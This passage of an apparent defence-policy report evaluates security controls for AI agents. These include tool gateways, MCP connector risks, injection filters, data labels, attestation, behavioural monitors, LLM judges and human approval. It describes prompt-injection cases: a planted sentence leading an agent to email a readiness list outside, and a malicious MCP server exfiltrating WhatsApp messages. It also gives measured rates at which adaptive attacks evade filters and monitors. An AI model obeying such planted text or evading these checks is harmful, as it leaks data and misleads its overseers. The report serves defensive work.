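Three of the five can stop the theft, and all three are worth having because they fail in different circumstances. If a unit's own script calls a model through the API, the script makes the tool calls itself and they bypass the platform's gateway, but the query still reaches the database and the message still reaches the mail server. If someone has mislabelled the readiness list, the database releases it and the mail server is the last control that can catch it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls wherever information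 enters or leaves the system, including user inputs, tool calls and the model's own processing.

The check between agents would matter if the officer's agent passed its queries to a parts agent, because an ordinary request could then contain the planted sentence. An enforcement point can block any action that the token does not authorize, but the parts agent's software should still treat the text of the request as untrusted, as it would a report from an unknown source.

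None of the five stops the sentence from falsifying the commander's summary. Preventing that depends on how the agent handles the text it reads.

### Gateways for tool calls

A tool gateway is the enforcement point between the model and its tools. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of Fortinet Federal, recommended one to government officials in October. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he told them. His company sells network security products, but researchers without a commercial interest have reached the same view.

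A gateway is more effective when it checks more of each call. A rule that permits "send email" allows both of the agent's emails, while a rule that permits only "send email to the commander" blocks the second. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises checking the details of every call against a fixed format, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use them. For the parts query, the gateway could accept only valid part numbers and limit the results to, for example, 50 rows.

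Since the 1970s, computer security has used the *reference monitor* as the standard for components that control access. Every request must pass through it, an attacker must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for somebody to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to agents. A gateway that uses a second language model to flag suspicious calls does not meet the standard, because nobody can fully verify the second model and hostile text can mislead it as well as the agent.

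*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a gateway that treats the whole agent as untrusted. It intercepts each tool call, and when it finds a violation, it returns an explanation so that the agent can correct itself and finish the task. The paper reports that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and that agents completed 1.45% less of their work on average. These results are excellent, but they come from the designers' own tests, and several earlier defences looked just as good until others attacked them.

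### Connector protocols

A gateway has to parse the messages it inspects, and more and more of them use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Software on the agent's side connects to an MCP server in front of each tool. The server replies with ordinary-language descriptions of what it can do, which the model reads to choose a tool. This gives outsiders another way to put text in front of the model. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often, and they want standard descriptions without persuasive language.

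The NSA finds that MCP spread faster than its security developed. Authorisation is optional, and the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. It also sets no binding rules for renewing or revoking tokens. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

NSA's cases show how these weaknesses combine. Researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. Without accessing WhatsApp itself, the malicious server used its tool descriptions to make the agent fetch the user's messages from the trusted server and expose them. To avoid detection, the server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. In another case, users of GitHub, a site for storing program code, gave an MCP tool blanket access to their accounts.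 A compromised tool could then copy material from private collections into public ones.

The WhatsApp case gives the supply officer a reason to keep the parts database and any public-web tool in separate sessions. On a larger scale, NSA similarly recommends grouping tools and models by the classification of the data they handle and using local servers for private data. It also recommends signing messages, setting expiry times for them and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers. It is less confident about security proxies that can inspect MCP traffic, which it calls limited and "still maturing", so a component that buys one should also keep strict rules at the database and the network edge.

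### Outbound limits, sandboxes and network segments

An outbound allow-list names the destinations a platform may contact and blocks everything else. NSA suggests a filtering proxy that specifies both the addresses and the permitted methods of access. The methods matter because data can still leak through an approved destination, as the GitHub case showed. A list that allows an agent to read from a site should not automatically allow it to post there. Reading can also leak data, since the agent can put sensitive words into the address or search it requests.

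A *sandbox* confines a program to the files, memory and connections it needs. Suppose the officer's agent uses a plug-in to extract text from reports, and a malformed file exploits a flaw in the plug-in. If the sandbox allows access to only one folder and no network, the attacker gains control of very little. NSA recommends that the operating system enforce these limits on every tool. But the theft could still happen with every program sandboxed, because the planted sentence works through calls the agent is allowed to make and doesn't need a software flaw.

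Microsegmentation puts similar limits around groups of machines. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to place high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to logs. If the customer support agent in their earlier scenario had been in its own segment, the attacker could not have moved so easily to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

Network segments help less with agents built in the GenAI.mil portal, because thousands of them may run inside one vendor's service, and a segment around that service contains them all. Separation between those agents depends on the vendor's software, which the department cannot inspect as easily as its own firewalls. Where agents run separately, administrators will need software to create and change the segments, though a mistaken rule could cut off a working unit. Stanton supports automated configuration changes, but *DISA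 boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports his warning that the department's networks are currently too complex and varied for them.

### Recognising hostile text

All these controls act on what the agent tries to do. Other defences are meant to keep the model from obeying the planted sentence. A *filter* scans each report before the model reads it and removes or flags anything that resembles an attack. *Spotlighting* marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text than to instructions from the user.

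These methods do well against attacks their designers have seen. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such fixed attacks with an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve its text and learned only whether it had succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. DataFilter's failure rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%, and ProtectAI's from 7.2% to 15.4%. With no defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time.

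Stronger attackers succeed even more often. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) and Narisetty and colleagues both cite work by Nasr and others, who attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attack success rates reported for most of these defences had been close to zero. Nasr's team broke most of them more than 90% of the time and broke spotlighting more than 95% of the time. Human attackers eventually got past every defence they tried.

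Training has made models much harder to mislead, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that attacks hidden in programming work succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, so some attacks evidently kept failing for the same reason. If the measured rates carried over to the maintenance reports, an attacker who could add a sentence to them every morning would have a better than even chance of succeeding within four months.

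Filters also remove useful material. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 harder tasks in which outside text also contained helpful instructions, such as a notice to log in before paying. The same two filters could not reliably distinguish these instructions from attacks, and the agents completed almost none of the tasks. A maintenance report with an instruction to order two of a part instead of one would cause the same problem.

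The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as a payee, and 87.5% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. In the last case, hostile text can look like another of the document's instructions, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect. The officer's morning summary belongs in the middle group because she names the job but the agent gets the part numbers from the reports.

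### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of each query before adding the user's text. Better detection had not solved it, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so an agent's designer has to separate them outside the model.

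*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs, applied here to the morning summary.

| Design | How the run would work | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the officer's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model cannot write a summary |
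| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens a report | Alter the planned email, or the details of a planned query |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each report and returns only set fields, such as a part number and a status | Falsify the entry for its own report |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools without seeing the reports, while another reads them and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model produces |
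| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which ordinary software runs on the reports | Alter the text of the email |
| Context minimisation | The platform deletes the officer's request once it has turned it into a database query | Act through the reports, because this design guards against text pasted into requests |

Planning every action before opening any report would prevent the theft. The plan would contain 40 calls to open reports, a query of the parts table and one email to the commander. It would not contain the query for the readiness list or the second email, and the software would refuse to add either once the agent had opened a report. The sentence could still change what the commander reads, however.

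Map-reduce limits that damage. If a separate model reads each of the 40 reports and may return only a part number and one of three status codes, the sentence can corrupt one entry but cannot affect the other 39. It could make a failing part appear as delivered, but so could anyone able to write "delivered" in the report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. That imaginary agent would also repeat a false status, so the remaining problem is unreliable reports, which armies already faced before they used agents.

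The dual-model design allows less restricted text. The planning model refers to the reading model's output by a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real text only when it makes the tool call. The planning model can therefore direct the text to the commander without reading it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar division of duties, with separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting.

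Labels that travel with the data can enforce the same separation. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), each piece of data carries one label saying whether it is trusted and another listing who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and

readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B ∩ readers of C.

A tool call may then send data out only if every recipient is on the resulting list of permitted readers. The outside address is not a permitted reader of the readiness list, so the software refuses to send the email regardless of the planted sentence's content, and it does not have to recognise an attack to do so.

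All of this depends on correct labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, assumes that labels already exist or that software can infer them from context. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Most systems also treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if an officer pastes a contractor's email into her request, the email is trusted as much as her own words. Labels also can't cover some information. If an agent sends a message only when a secret figure is high, the message's arrival reveals that the figure is high.

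### What the stronger designs cost

These designs appear close to a solution on fixed tests. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute design with labels, completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL processed almost three times as much text as the undefended agent.

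Independent tests with adaptive attacks are few, but mostly encouraging. In the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which uses rules to limit each tool call, and 6.4% of the time against DRIFT, which checks calls against an initial plan. Ma and colleagues, some of whom designed a system similar to CaMeL called ROPE, argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat either system if the policies are correct. Narisetty's team, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, found that Progent cut attack success on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handmade adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They call this one data point on a weak model, and they did not test a stronger, optimised attack.

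Agents complete fewer ordinary tasks with these defenses in place. DRIFT reduced the share completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven points. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. This was much worse than its designers reported, perhaps because smaller models write poorer programs.

Open-ended work is even harder to secure. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes, while all of their own tasks do. CaMeL and DRIFT, which rely on the initial plan, completed far fewer of these tasks, and Progent had difficulty writing accurate rules for larger sets of tools. Li and colleagues concluded that almost all ten defences they tested were either insecure or too restrictive to deploy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes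 that isolation works but makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources.

For the morning summary, the evidence favours a fixed plan, a separate reader for each report, and a gateway configured with the commander's address. A filter is worth adding if it flags suspicious reports for a person to review instead of deleting their contents. An agent investigating falling readiness has to combine sources and revise its plan, and no tested design allows that freely while reliably resisting attack. That agent should have read-only access and report to the officer who asked.

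### Labels on records

Both the database and the flow rules depend on labels, so a component has to decide how finely to label its data. With a single label on the whole parts database, the price of a bolt would be subject to the same restrictions as the state of a tank company. Labeling each record lets the database return the bolt's price and withhold the tank company's state in response to the same query, whichever agent or script sends it.

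Few data collections are labelled well enough to control what an agent can reach. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a summary of a closed discussion among federal officials, reports gaps in classification and tagging across agencies. Even a well-labelled record can lose its protection when someone copies it into a spreadsheet and uploads the file to a chat. The platform can preserve the label by reading the file's markings on upload and refusing unmarked files from sensitive systems, though staff will object to the refusals.

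Record labels control what goes into an answer, but they do not determine how sensitive the answer is. In Garrett Lee's hypothetical case, which MeriTalk reported, an AI system draws a readiness forecast from four properly protected sources. Suppose that all four are unclassified and that 30 officers may read all of them. The intersection rule lets those same 30 officers read the forecast and leaves it unclassified. Yet an adversary would value the forecast far more than any of the sources, and a classification official might well decide that it belonged on the secret network.

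### Labels on answers

An answer should start with at least the strictest label of anything the agent read to produce it. Software can apply this rule without judging the content, but the rule also makes some labels stricter than they need to be. A lunch menu written in a session that opened one sensitive file would be labelled sensitive, and staff who see enough of these labels will stop respecting them. Starting a new session for each task reduces the problem.

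Data owners can then add rules for known combinations. A rule might require a higher label, or a review before release, for any answer that draws on both maintenance and deployment records for a named unit. Like the forbidden pairs of actions in a delegation token, these rules cover only combinations that somebody thought of beforehand. A second model can look for combinations that nobody listed. Because it can make mistakes and attackers can mislead it, it should be able to raise a label but never lower one.

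If GenAI.mil produces a secret assessment on an IL5 system, labeling it secret comes too late, because the information is already on a system not approved to hold it. For the most dangerous combinations of sources, the platform should refuse to open the last one, so that the full set never reaches one session. It could also offer a less precise answer, such as a figure for the whole brigade that omits individual units and dates.

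A determined officer can get around these controls by asking separate questions on separate days and combining the answers herself, as she could with paper files. An agent can combine information faster and may produce something sensitive without anyone intending it, so the controls are most useful against accidents.

### Boundaries between commands and classification levels

Labels also have to remain intact when data moves between organisations that accept different risks. For example, Stanton's corps commander may accept risky data as long as a security appliance checks whatever returns to the wider SIPRNet. According to Harper, Stanton wants the risk "isolated to that commander's purview" and expects microsegmentation, full visibility of the data and policy enforcement points to keep it there.

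Stanton was talking about data in general, and he did not say what the appliance would look for. Agents make screening harder. Suppose the corps takes in unvetted maintenance reports from an allied army, and one contains a planted instruction. The corps's agent writes a misleading summary, a risk the commander accepted. The summary then goes to a higher headquarters, where another agent reads it. The instruction may survive in the summary, and a scanner that looks for malicious software would miss it because it is ordinary text.

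Three measures would limit the effects of the commander's decision to the corps. Text from the corps should carry an "untrusted" label that agents elsewhere must respect. Where possible, information should be sent as numbers and codes in fixed fields, which leave no room for an instruction. A corps agent's credentials should stop working at the corps boundary, so that another agent acting for the corps beyond it must obtain its own authority there.

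Secrecy rules prevent information from moving down from SIPRNet to the unclassified NIPRNet, but they generally let it move up. Someone could therefore copy an unclassified report containing planted text to SIPRNet without breaking a secrecy rule, and the text could mislead an agent that reads secret files. To address this risk, Narisetty and colleagues use Biba, an old integrity model in which anything that has read less trustworthy data may not act on more trustworthy systems.

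A network with no route to the internet would stop the agent from emailing the readiness list to a stranger, but the planted sentence could still make the agent falsify a secret summary or slip secret details into a document that staff were preparing to release at a lower level. Everything a SIPRNet session produces after opening secret material should therefore count as secret until a person with the right authority has reviewed it. The department plans to put the same commercial models on both networks, so a component should also ensure that the two networks share no memory or project files.

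### Models, plug-ins and reference data

Every control so far assumes that the components are genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attackers who publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. NSA reports that some MCP systems automatically look up tool names in public registries, so a matching name was enough to load an attacker's code. Participants in ATARC's discussion worried about a simpler route, in which staff bring unvetted AI tools into secure environments because the tools are easy to install.

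The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, a registry of trusted third-party components, and a *software bill of materials*, which lists the parts inside a product. When a flaw is found in one part, an administrator can use the bill to find every agent that depends on that part. NSA adds that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, and it advises keeping approved ones in an internal registry after a strict code review.

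The malicious server in the WhatsApp attack changed its description while running, so an approved version number would not have caught it. The platform could take a fingerprint of each tool's description when an official approves it and have the gateway refuse the tool if the description changes. The code behind the description could still change on a server the department does not control, which is another reason to run servers locally.

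Models are harder to check because a bill of materials can list the software around a model but not what the model learned. The Five Eyes agencies warn that corrupted training data can bias a model's decisions. The department cannot examine the training data of the commercial models on GenAI.mil, so it has to rely on vendors' assurances and on testing each version. The classifiers in injection filters are also models, often downloaded for free, and need the same scrutiny.

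Reference data may be the easiest component to attack, because many people have a legitimate reason to edit it. If someone changed the parts table to list the wrong substitute for a rotor blade, every agent that consulted it would repeat the error. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not catch this, nor would a gateway that refuses unusual tool calls. The table needs a named owner, a second person to approve changes to safety-critical entries, and signed versions that agents can verify. If a bad entry still gets through, the owner can check the register to see which agents use the table and whose summaries need correcting.

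## Verifying an agent while it works

At five in the morning, the issuing service signs a token for the supply officer's agent based on the facts at that time. Ten minutes later, the server may have malware, someone may have swapped one of the agent's tools, or the agent may have read the planted sentence. Continuous verification repeats the checks while the agent works, so the platform can reduce or withdraw access when the facts change. For an agent, the checks have to cover three separate questions.

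| Question | What the platform compares | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this still the same agent? | Its credential, run label and owner with the register | Whether someone has altered it |
| Is its software unchanged? | Its program, instructions, tools and model version with the approved ones | Whether text it has read has misled it |
| Does this action fit its task? | The call with the plan, the limits and the run so far | Whether what it writes is true |

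Standard zero trust handles the first two questions well, using certificates and attestation. Both answers were "yes" throughout the morning of the theft. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent in that position a "hijacked authorized agent".

### When to check again

A platform can recheck an agent on a schedule, after a set number of calls, or when something changes. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an access system that repeats its evaluation every ten minutes and whenever the policy or a session's circumstances change. For the officer's agent, relevant changes would include the officer leaving her post, a new model version, an altered tool description and a malware alert on the server. The platform should also recheck when the agent first opens text from an untrusted source, a trigger that access systems for people rarely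 need.

Verifying an agent only on a schedule leaves long gaps for a fast program. At an assumed two calls a second, an agent makes 1,200 calls in ten minutes. A credential that nobody can revoke early creates a similar gap. An attacker who takes over the same agent just after a renewal can make up to 7,200 calls if the credential lasts an hour, or up to 600 if it lasts five minutes.

Shorter credential lifetimes mean more work for the issuing service. If 100,000 agents ran at once, renewing every hour would average about 28 renewals a second, and renewing every five minutes about 333. Shorter lifetimes also do little to prevent a small theft. A thief needs only two calls to steal the readiness list, one to read it and one to send it, and even a five-minute credential allows far more than that.

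### Repeating the attestation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a software check that takes place just before the platform calls an agent's model. It compares the model and each tool with the approved versions, and a fingerprint of the standing instructions with the approved fingerprint. Any mismatch stops the run. The check would detect that someone had rewritten the officer's instructions overnight, even if they hadn't touched the program.

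The design exists only as a simulation, which does not measure the program file or the machine it runs on. It also doesn't repeat the check when a request reaches another agent. If the officer's agent passed a query to a warehouse agent whose instructions had been altered, the initial check would still succeed, so a component should repeat the check at every handover.

### Attesting behaviour

Li and colleagues extend attestation to cover an agent's behavior as well as its software. Their system, AEGIS, works in five steps and is designed for computing clusters where many research teams share machines and storage.

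1. Before a run, someone sets out the files, network addresses, tools, running time and data flows that the task allows. A language model can draft this profile from a description of the task. The system signs the profile and ties it to that job.
2. A probe in the operating system records which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts.
3. Every second, the machine sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier.
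4. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also looks across agents, in case one leaves data in a shared folder for another to collect.
5. Depending on the severity of a violation, the system slows the job, cuts its access to files, suspends it or ends it.

The researchers ran four types of attack on one server, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, half the one-second reporting interval, because the attacks began midway through it. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to 50 milliseconds, and reporting every ten seconds raised it to five seconds. On recorded traces of the same attacks, a data-loss filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four types, while a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none.

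But those detections came after the hijacked agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. These amounts are nearly the same as in a separate study where the attacks ran to completion, so most of the thefts had probably finished before the alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS contains an attack but doesn't prevent its first step. Containment is useful against an agent copying a large archive, but an email needs to be checked before it is sent.

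The evidence on false alarms is limited. AEGIS raised none in 42 legitimate actions, but a system that wrongly flags 7% of legitimate actions would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. In the controlled tests, one of the four detections depended on an optional layer that matches known attack text, and this layer is less effective when attackers reword the text.

AEGIS would be a poor fit for the officer's agent. Its probe records connections to the mail server and the parts database, but not the email's recipient or the database table. The agent's two emails would look much the same unless the readiness list was large enough to exceed a data limit. The department also cannot install a probe inside a vendor's service, where agents built in the GenAI.mil portal run. The method suits agents that work on files on the department's own servers, as long as an attacker does not control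 the operating system.

### Comparing actions with a plan

A declared plan gives the platform a more precise description of the task, and a gateway can enforce such a plan for the morning summary. Enforcing a plan is harder on long tasks, because the agent often has good reasons to change it.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives two ways to handle changes to an agent's plan. The platform can recheck the whole plan after each change, which is practical for small plans, or it can check only the change and the limits it affects. In both cases, the change takes effect only after it passes. For instance, a programming agent might be free to revise how it tests a repair, but no revision could let it change credentials or release the software.

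The agent investigating falling readiness could then open approved sources in any order as it found new evidence, but an attacker could influence which ones it chose.

The monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) can allow an agent's call, refuse it, or remove a forbidden category of data and check the call again. For example, it could strip soldiers' medical details from a staffing report and let the rest through. It keeps blocked calls in an audit record for human reviewers, separate from the record the agent sees.

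### Behavioural baselines

When an agent has no declared plan, monitoring software can learn what it usually does and flag departures. Breaking Defense reported that Adm. Bradley of Special Operations Command wants behaviour, location and device health to inform access decisions, with networks increasingly responding automatically. He wants to know of a compromise "in minutes and not months".

A baseline would suit the officer's agent, which does the same work every morning, so a second email would stand out. An agent that investigates a new question each day has no routine to compare against. A vendor's model update could also change the behavior of thousands of agents overnight and trigger alarms for all of them.

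Behaviour can also be a poor guide to whether an agent has permission to run. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detectors on an agent and an ordinary script that ran the same commands with the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differed, so a detector that looked at behaviour alone had to flag both or neither.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes other limits of published attack detectors. One wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. Another performed well but needed labelled examples for every scenario, and a third needed the model's internal calculations, which the department is unlikely to get from a commercial vendor.

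Even a very good detector has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100,000 agents make 50 calls a day each, and that one call in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 5 million calls, of which 50 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce:

- true alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so 47 or 48 a day
- false alarms: 4,999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 5,000 a day

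Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take about 420 hours a day, or more than 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the false alarms interrupted users instead, staff would soon lose patience with the system.

Checking fewer calls helps more than slightly improving the detector. Suppose that only 100,000 of the 5 million calls send data or change a record, and that all 50 harmful calls are among them. The same detector, used only on those calls, would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in three would be real. But it would miss any harm done by calls that only read data.

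### Trust scores

NIST's model allows an access decision to rest on a weighted score, and Agentic-ZTA shows how one works. Each checking program returns a score *s* from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust) and a confidence *c* on the same scale. The trust score is the average of the scores, weighted by confidence:

T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Roy and colleagues use a threshold of 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one. In their worked example, four programs check a drone's identity, known threats, the condition of the device and the data policy. All four give a score of 1.0, so T is also 1.0. Now keep their confidences and suppose that the device check finds missing patches and gives only 0.3:

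T = (0.95 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 1) / 3.30 = 2.81 / 3.30 ≈ 0.852

The request still passes the stricter threshold, because three good results outweigh one bad one. If the device check gave a score of 0 with a confidence of only 0.35, T would rise to 0.88, so a severe but uncertain warning would count for less than a milder, confident one. Failing a requirement, such as having a patched server, should therefore be able to block access outright. Agentic-ZTA allows this for identity, certificates and known threats but not for the condition of the device.

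There is also no agreed way to choose a threshold. Sandjaja, Majeed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Design in Zero-Trust Distributed Networks* that one network may trust a user whom another rejects, which creates a weakness if the two share data. A score is also limited by its inputs. For example, the supply officer's agent could have scored 1.0 on all four checks on the morning of the theft.

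### Language models as access judges

Language models produce the scores in Agentic-ZTA. One agent coordinates eight others, three of which can refuse a request on their own. Each looks up the most relevant policies and uses them to reason to a verdict. The researchers tested the system on a simulated coalition network of drones, sensors and headquarters, with 160 invented access requests.

The language models got 95.0% of the decisions right, while ordinary if-then rules with the same policies got them all right. The models allowed three requests that they should have refused and refused five that they should have allowed. The published counts imply 78 improper and 82 proper requests, not the stated 80 of each, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The models took about 46 to 134 seconds per decision on a machine without a graphics processor, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the rules.

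Roy and colleagues argue that language models can explain their decisions, recognise new threats and apply a changed policy without new code. Their test could not show an advantage with new threats because the rules already covered every condition tested. Fast policy changes are also risky because anyone who can tamper with the stored policies can change the decisions.

The stronger objection is that hostile text can mislead the judge as well as the agent. The researchers reply that a compromised checking agent can block access but cannot grant it alone. This protection is limited because all the agents run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so text that deceives one may deceive the others. Details of each request go straight into the agents' prompts, and the study did not test prompt injection.

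A judge can avoid much hostile text if it isn't shown what the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of the company's programming agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages that the agent has read. In the supply officer's case, such a judge would see her request for a summary and then an attempt to send the readiness list to an outside address, and it could flag the mismatch without reading the planted sentence. It would still see any text that she had pasted into her request.

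In Anthropic's tests, this judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. At these rates, the 5 million calls in the earlier calculation would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 41 or 42 true ones. Office work differs from programming, and 52 cases are few, but the figures show that the calculation's assumptions about the detector were generous.

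Language models also take time to check calls. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a task with 200 calls takes ten seconds longer. The table compares the assumed 50 milliseconds with measured times, including those from *AgentTrust* (2026), which checks tool calls with rules and, optionally, a language model.

| Check | Time for each call | Added to 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed policy check | 50 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
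| AgentTrust, rules only | 1.72 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| AgentTrust with a language model | 1.46 seconds | Nearly 5 minutes |
| Agentic-ZTA, when it allows a request | 134 seconds | About 7.5 hours |

A ten-second delay would go unnoticed in a run that starts at five in the morning, but an agent defending a network might need to act sooner. In AgentTrust's own test of 300 scenarios, adding the language model cut missed attacks from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%.

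The evidence supports using language models for the third question, whether an action fits its task, and leaving the first two to rules. The model should only be able to block a call or refer it to a person. If it could also allow calls that the rules block, an attacker would only need to deceive the model.

### Keeping a person in the loop

Federal officials disagree about how often a person should approve what an agent does. At an October event covered by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents do the work and report back, with tightly restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

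The arithmetic supports Rojas. Spending ten seconds reviewing each of the assumed 5 million daily calls would take almost 14,000 hours a day, which would require more than 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts.

So many reviews would also be poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated judge caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

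Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own systems. Even so, a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is consistent with fatigue.

An independent study found better results for human reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some set standing rules in advance. Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Individual approval therefore blocked about six points more than the model, but that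 gap is smaller than the study's margins of error.

The two results are compatible. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. The standing rules did badly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under those rules. A component that wants firm limits should therefore have administrators set the prohibitions rather than leave each user to decide when asked.

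Approvals also fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the facts a reviewer needs may lie outside the action. An email with an attachment called "reconciliation" looks harmless unless the approval request shows that the contents came from the readiness list.

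Past approvals are also weak evidence that an agent is ready to work alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Army Cyber Command staff, who decide which tasks each agent may do alone, would learn more from checking a sample of finished work than from counting approvals.

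People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single step. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give reviewers more information, while most requests in commercial products show only a command. Part of the gap may exist because people have more opinions about a plan.

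The sensible compromise is for the officer to approve her agent's plan once, and after that only actions that nobody can undo, such as a message to a new recipient. Each request should name the recipient, list the records involved and identify the document the agent had just read. Despite its results, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that few commercial agents offer this compromise and that users often have to choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they barely control. The department may have to ask for this option in its contracts.

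### When a unit loses its link

Most of these checks need a connection to a decision point, and a unit in the field may lose that connection for hours because of terrain, damage or jamming. Agents on GenAI.mil would then stop anyway, since their models run in the vendors' cloud. A unit with its own model is a harder case. Suppose the officer's battalion runs her agent, a model and a copy of the parts database on a server in the field, while the decision point is at a distant headquarters.

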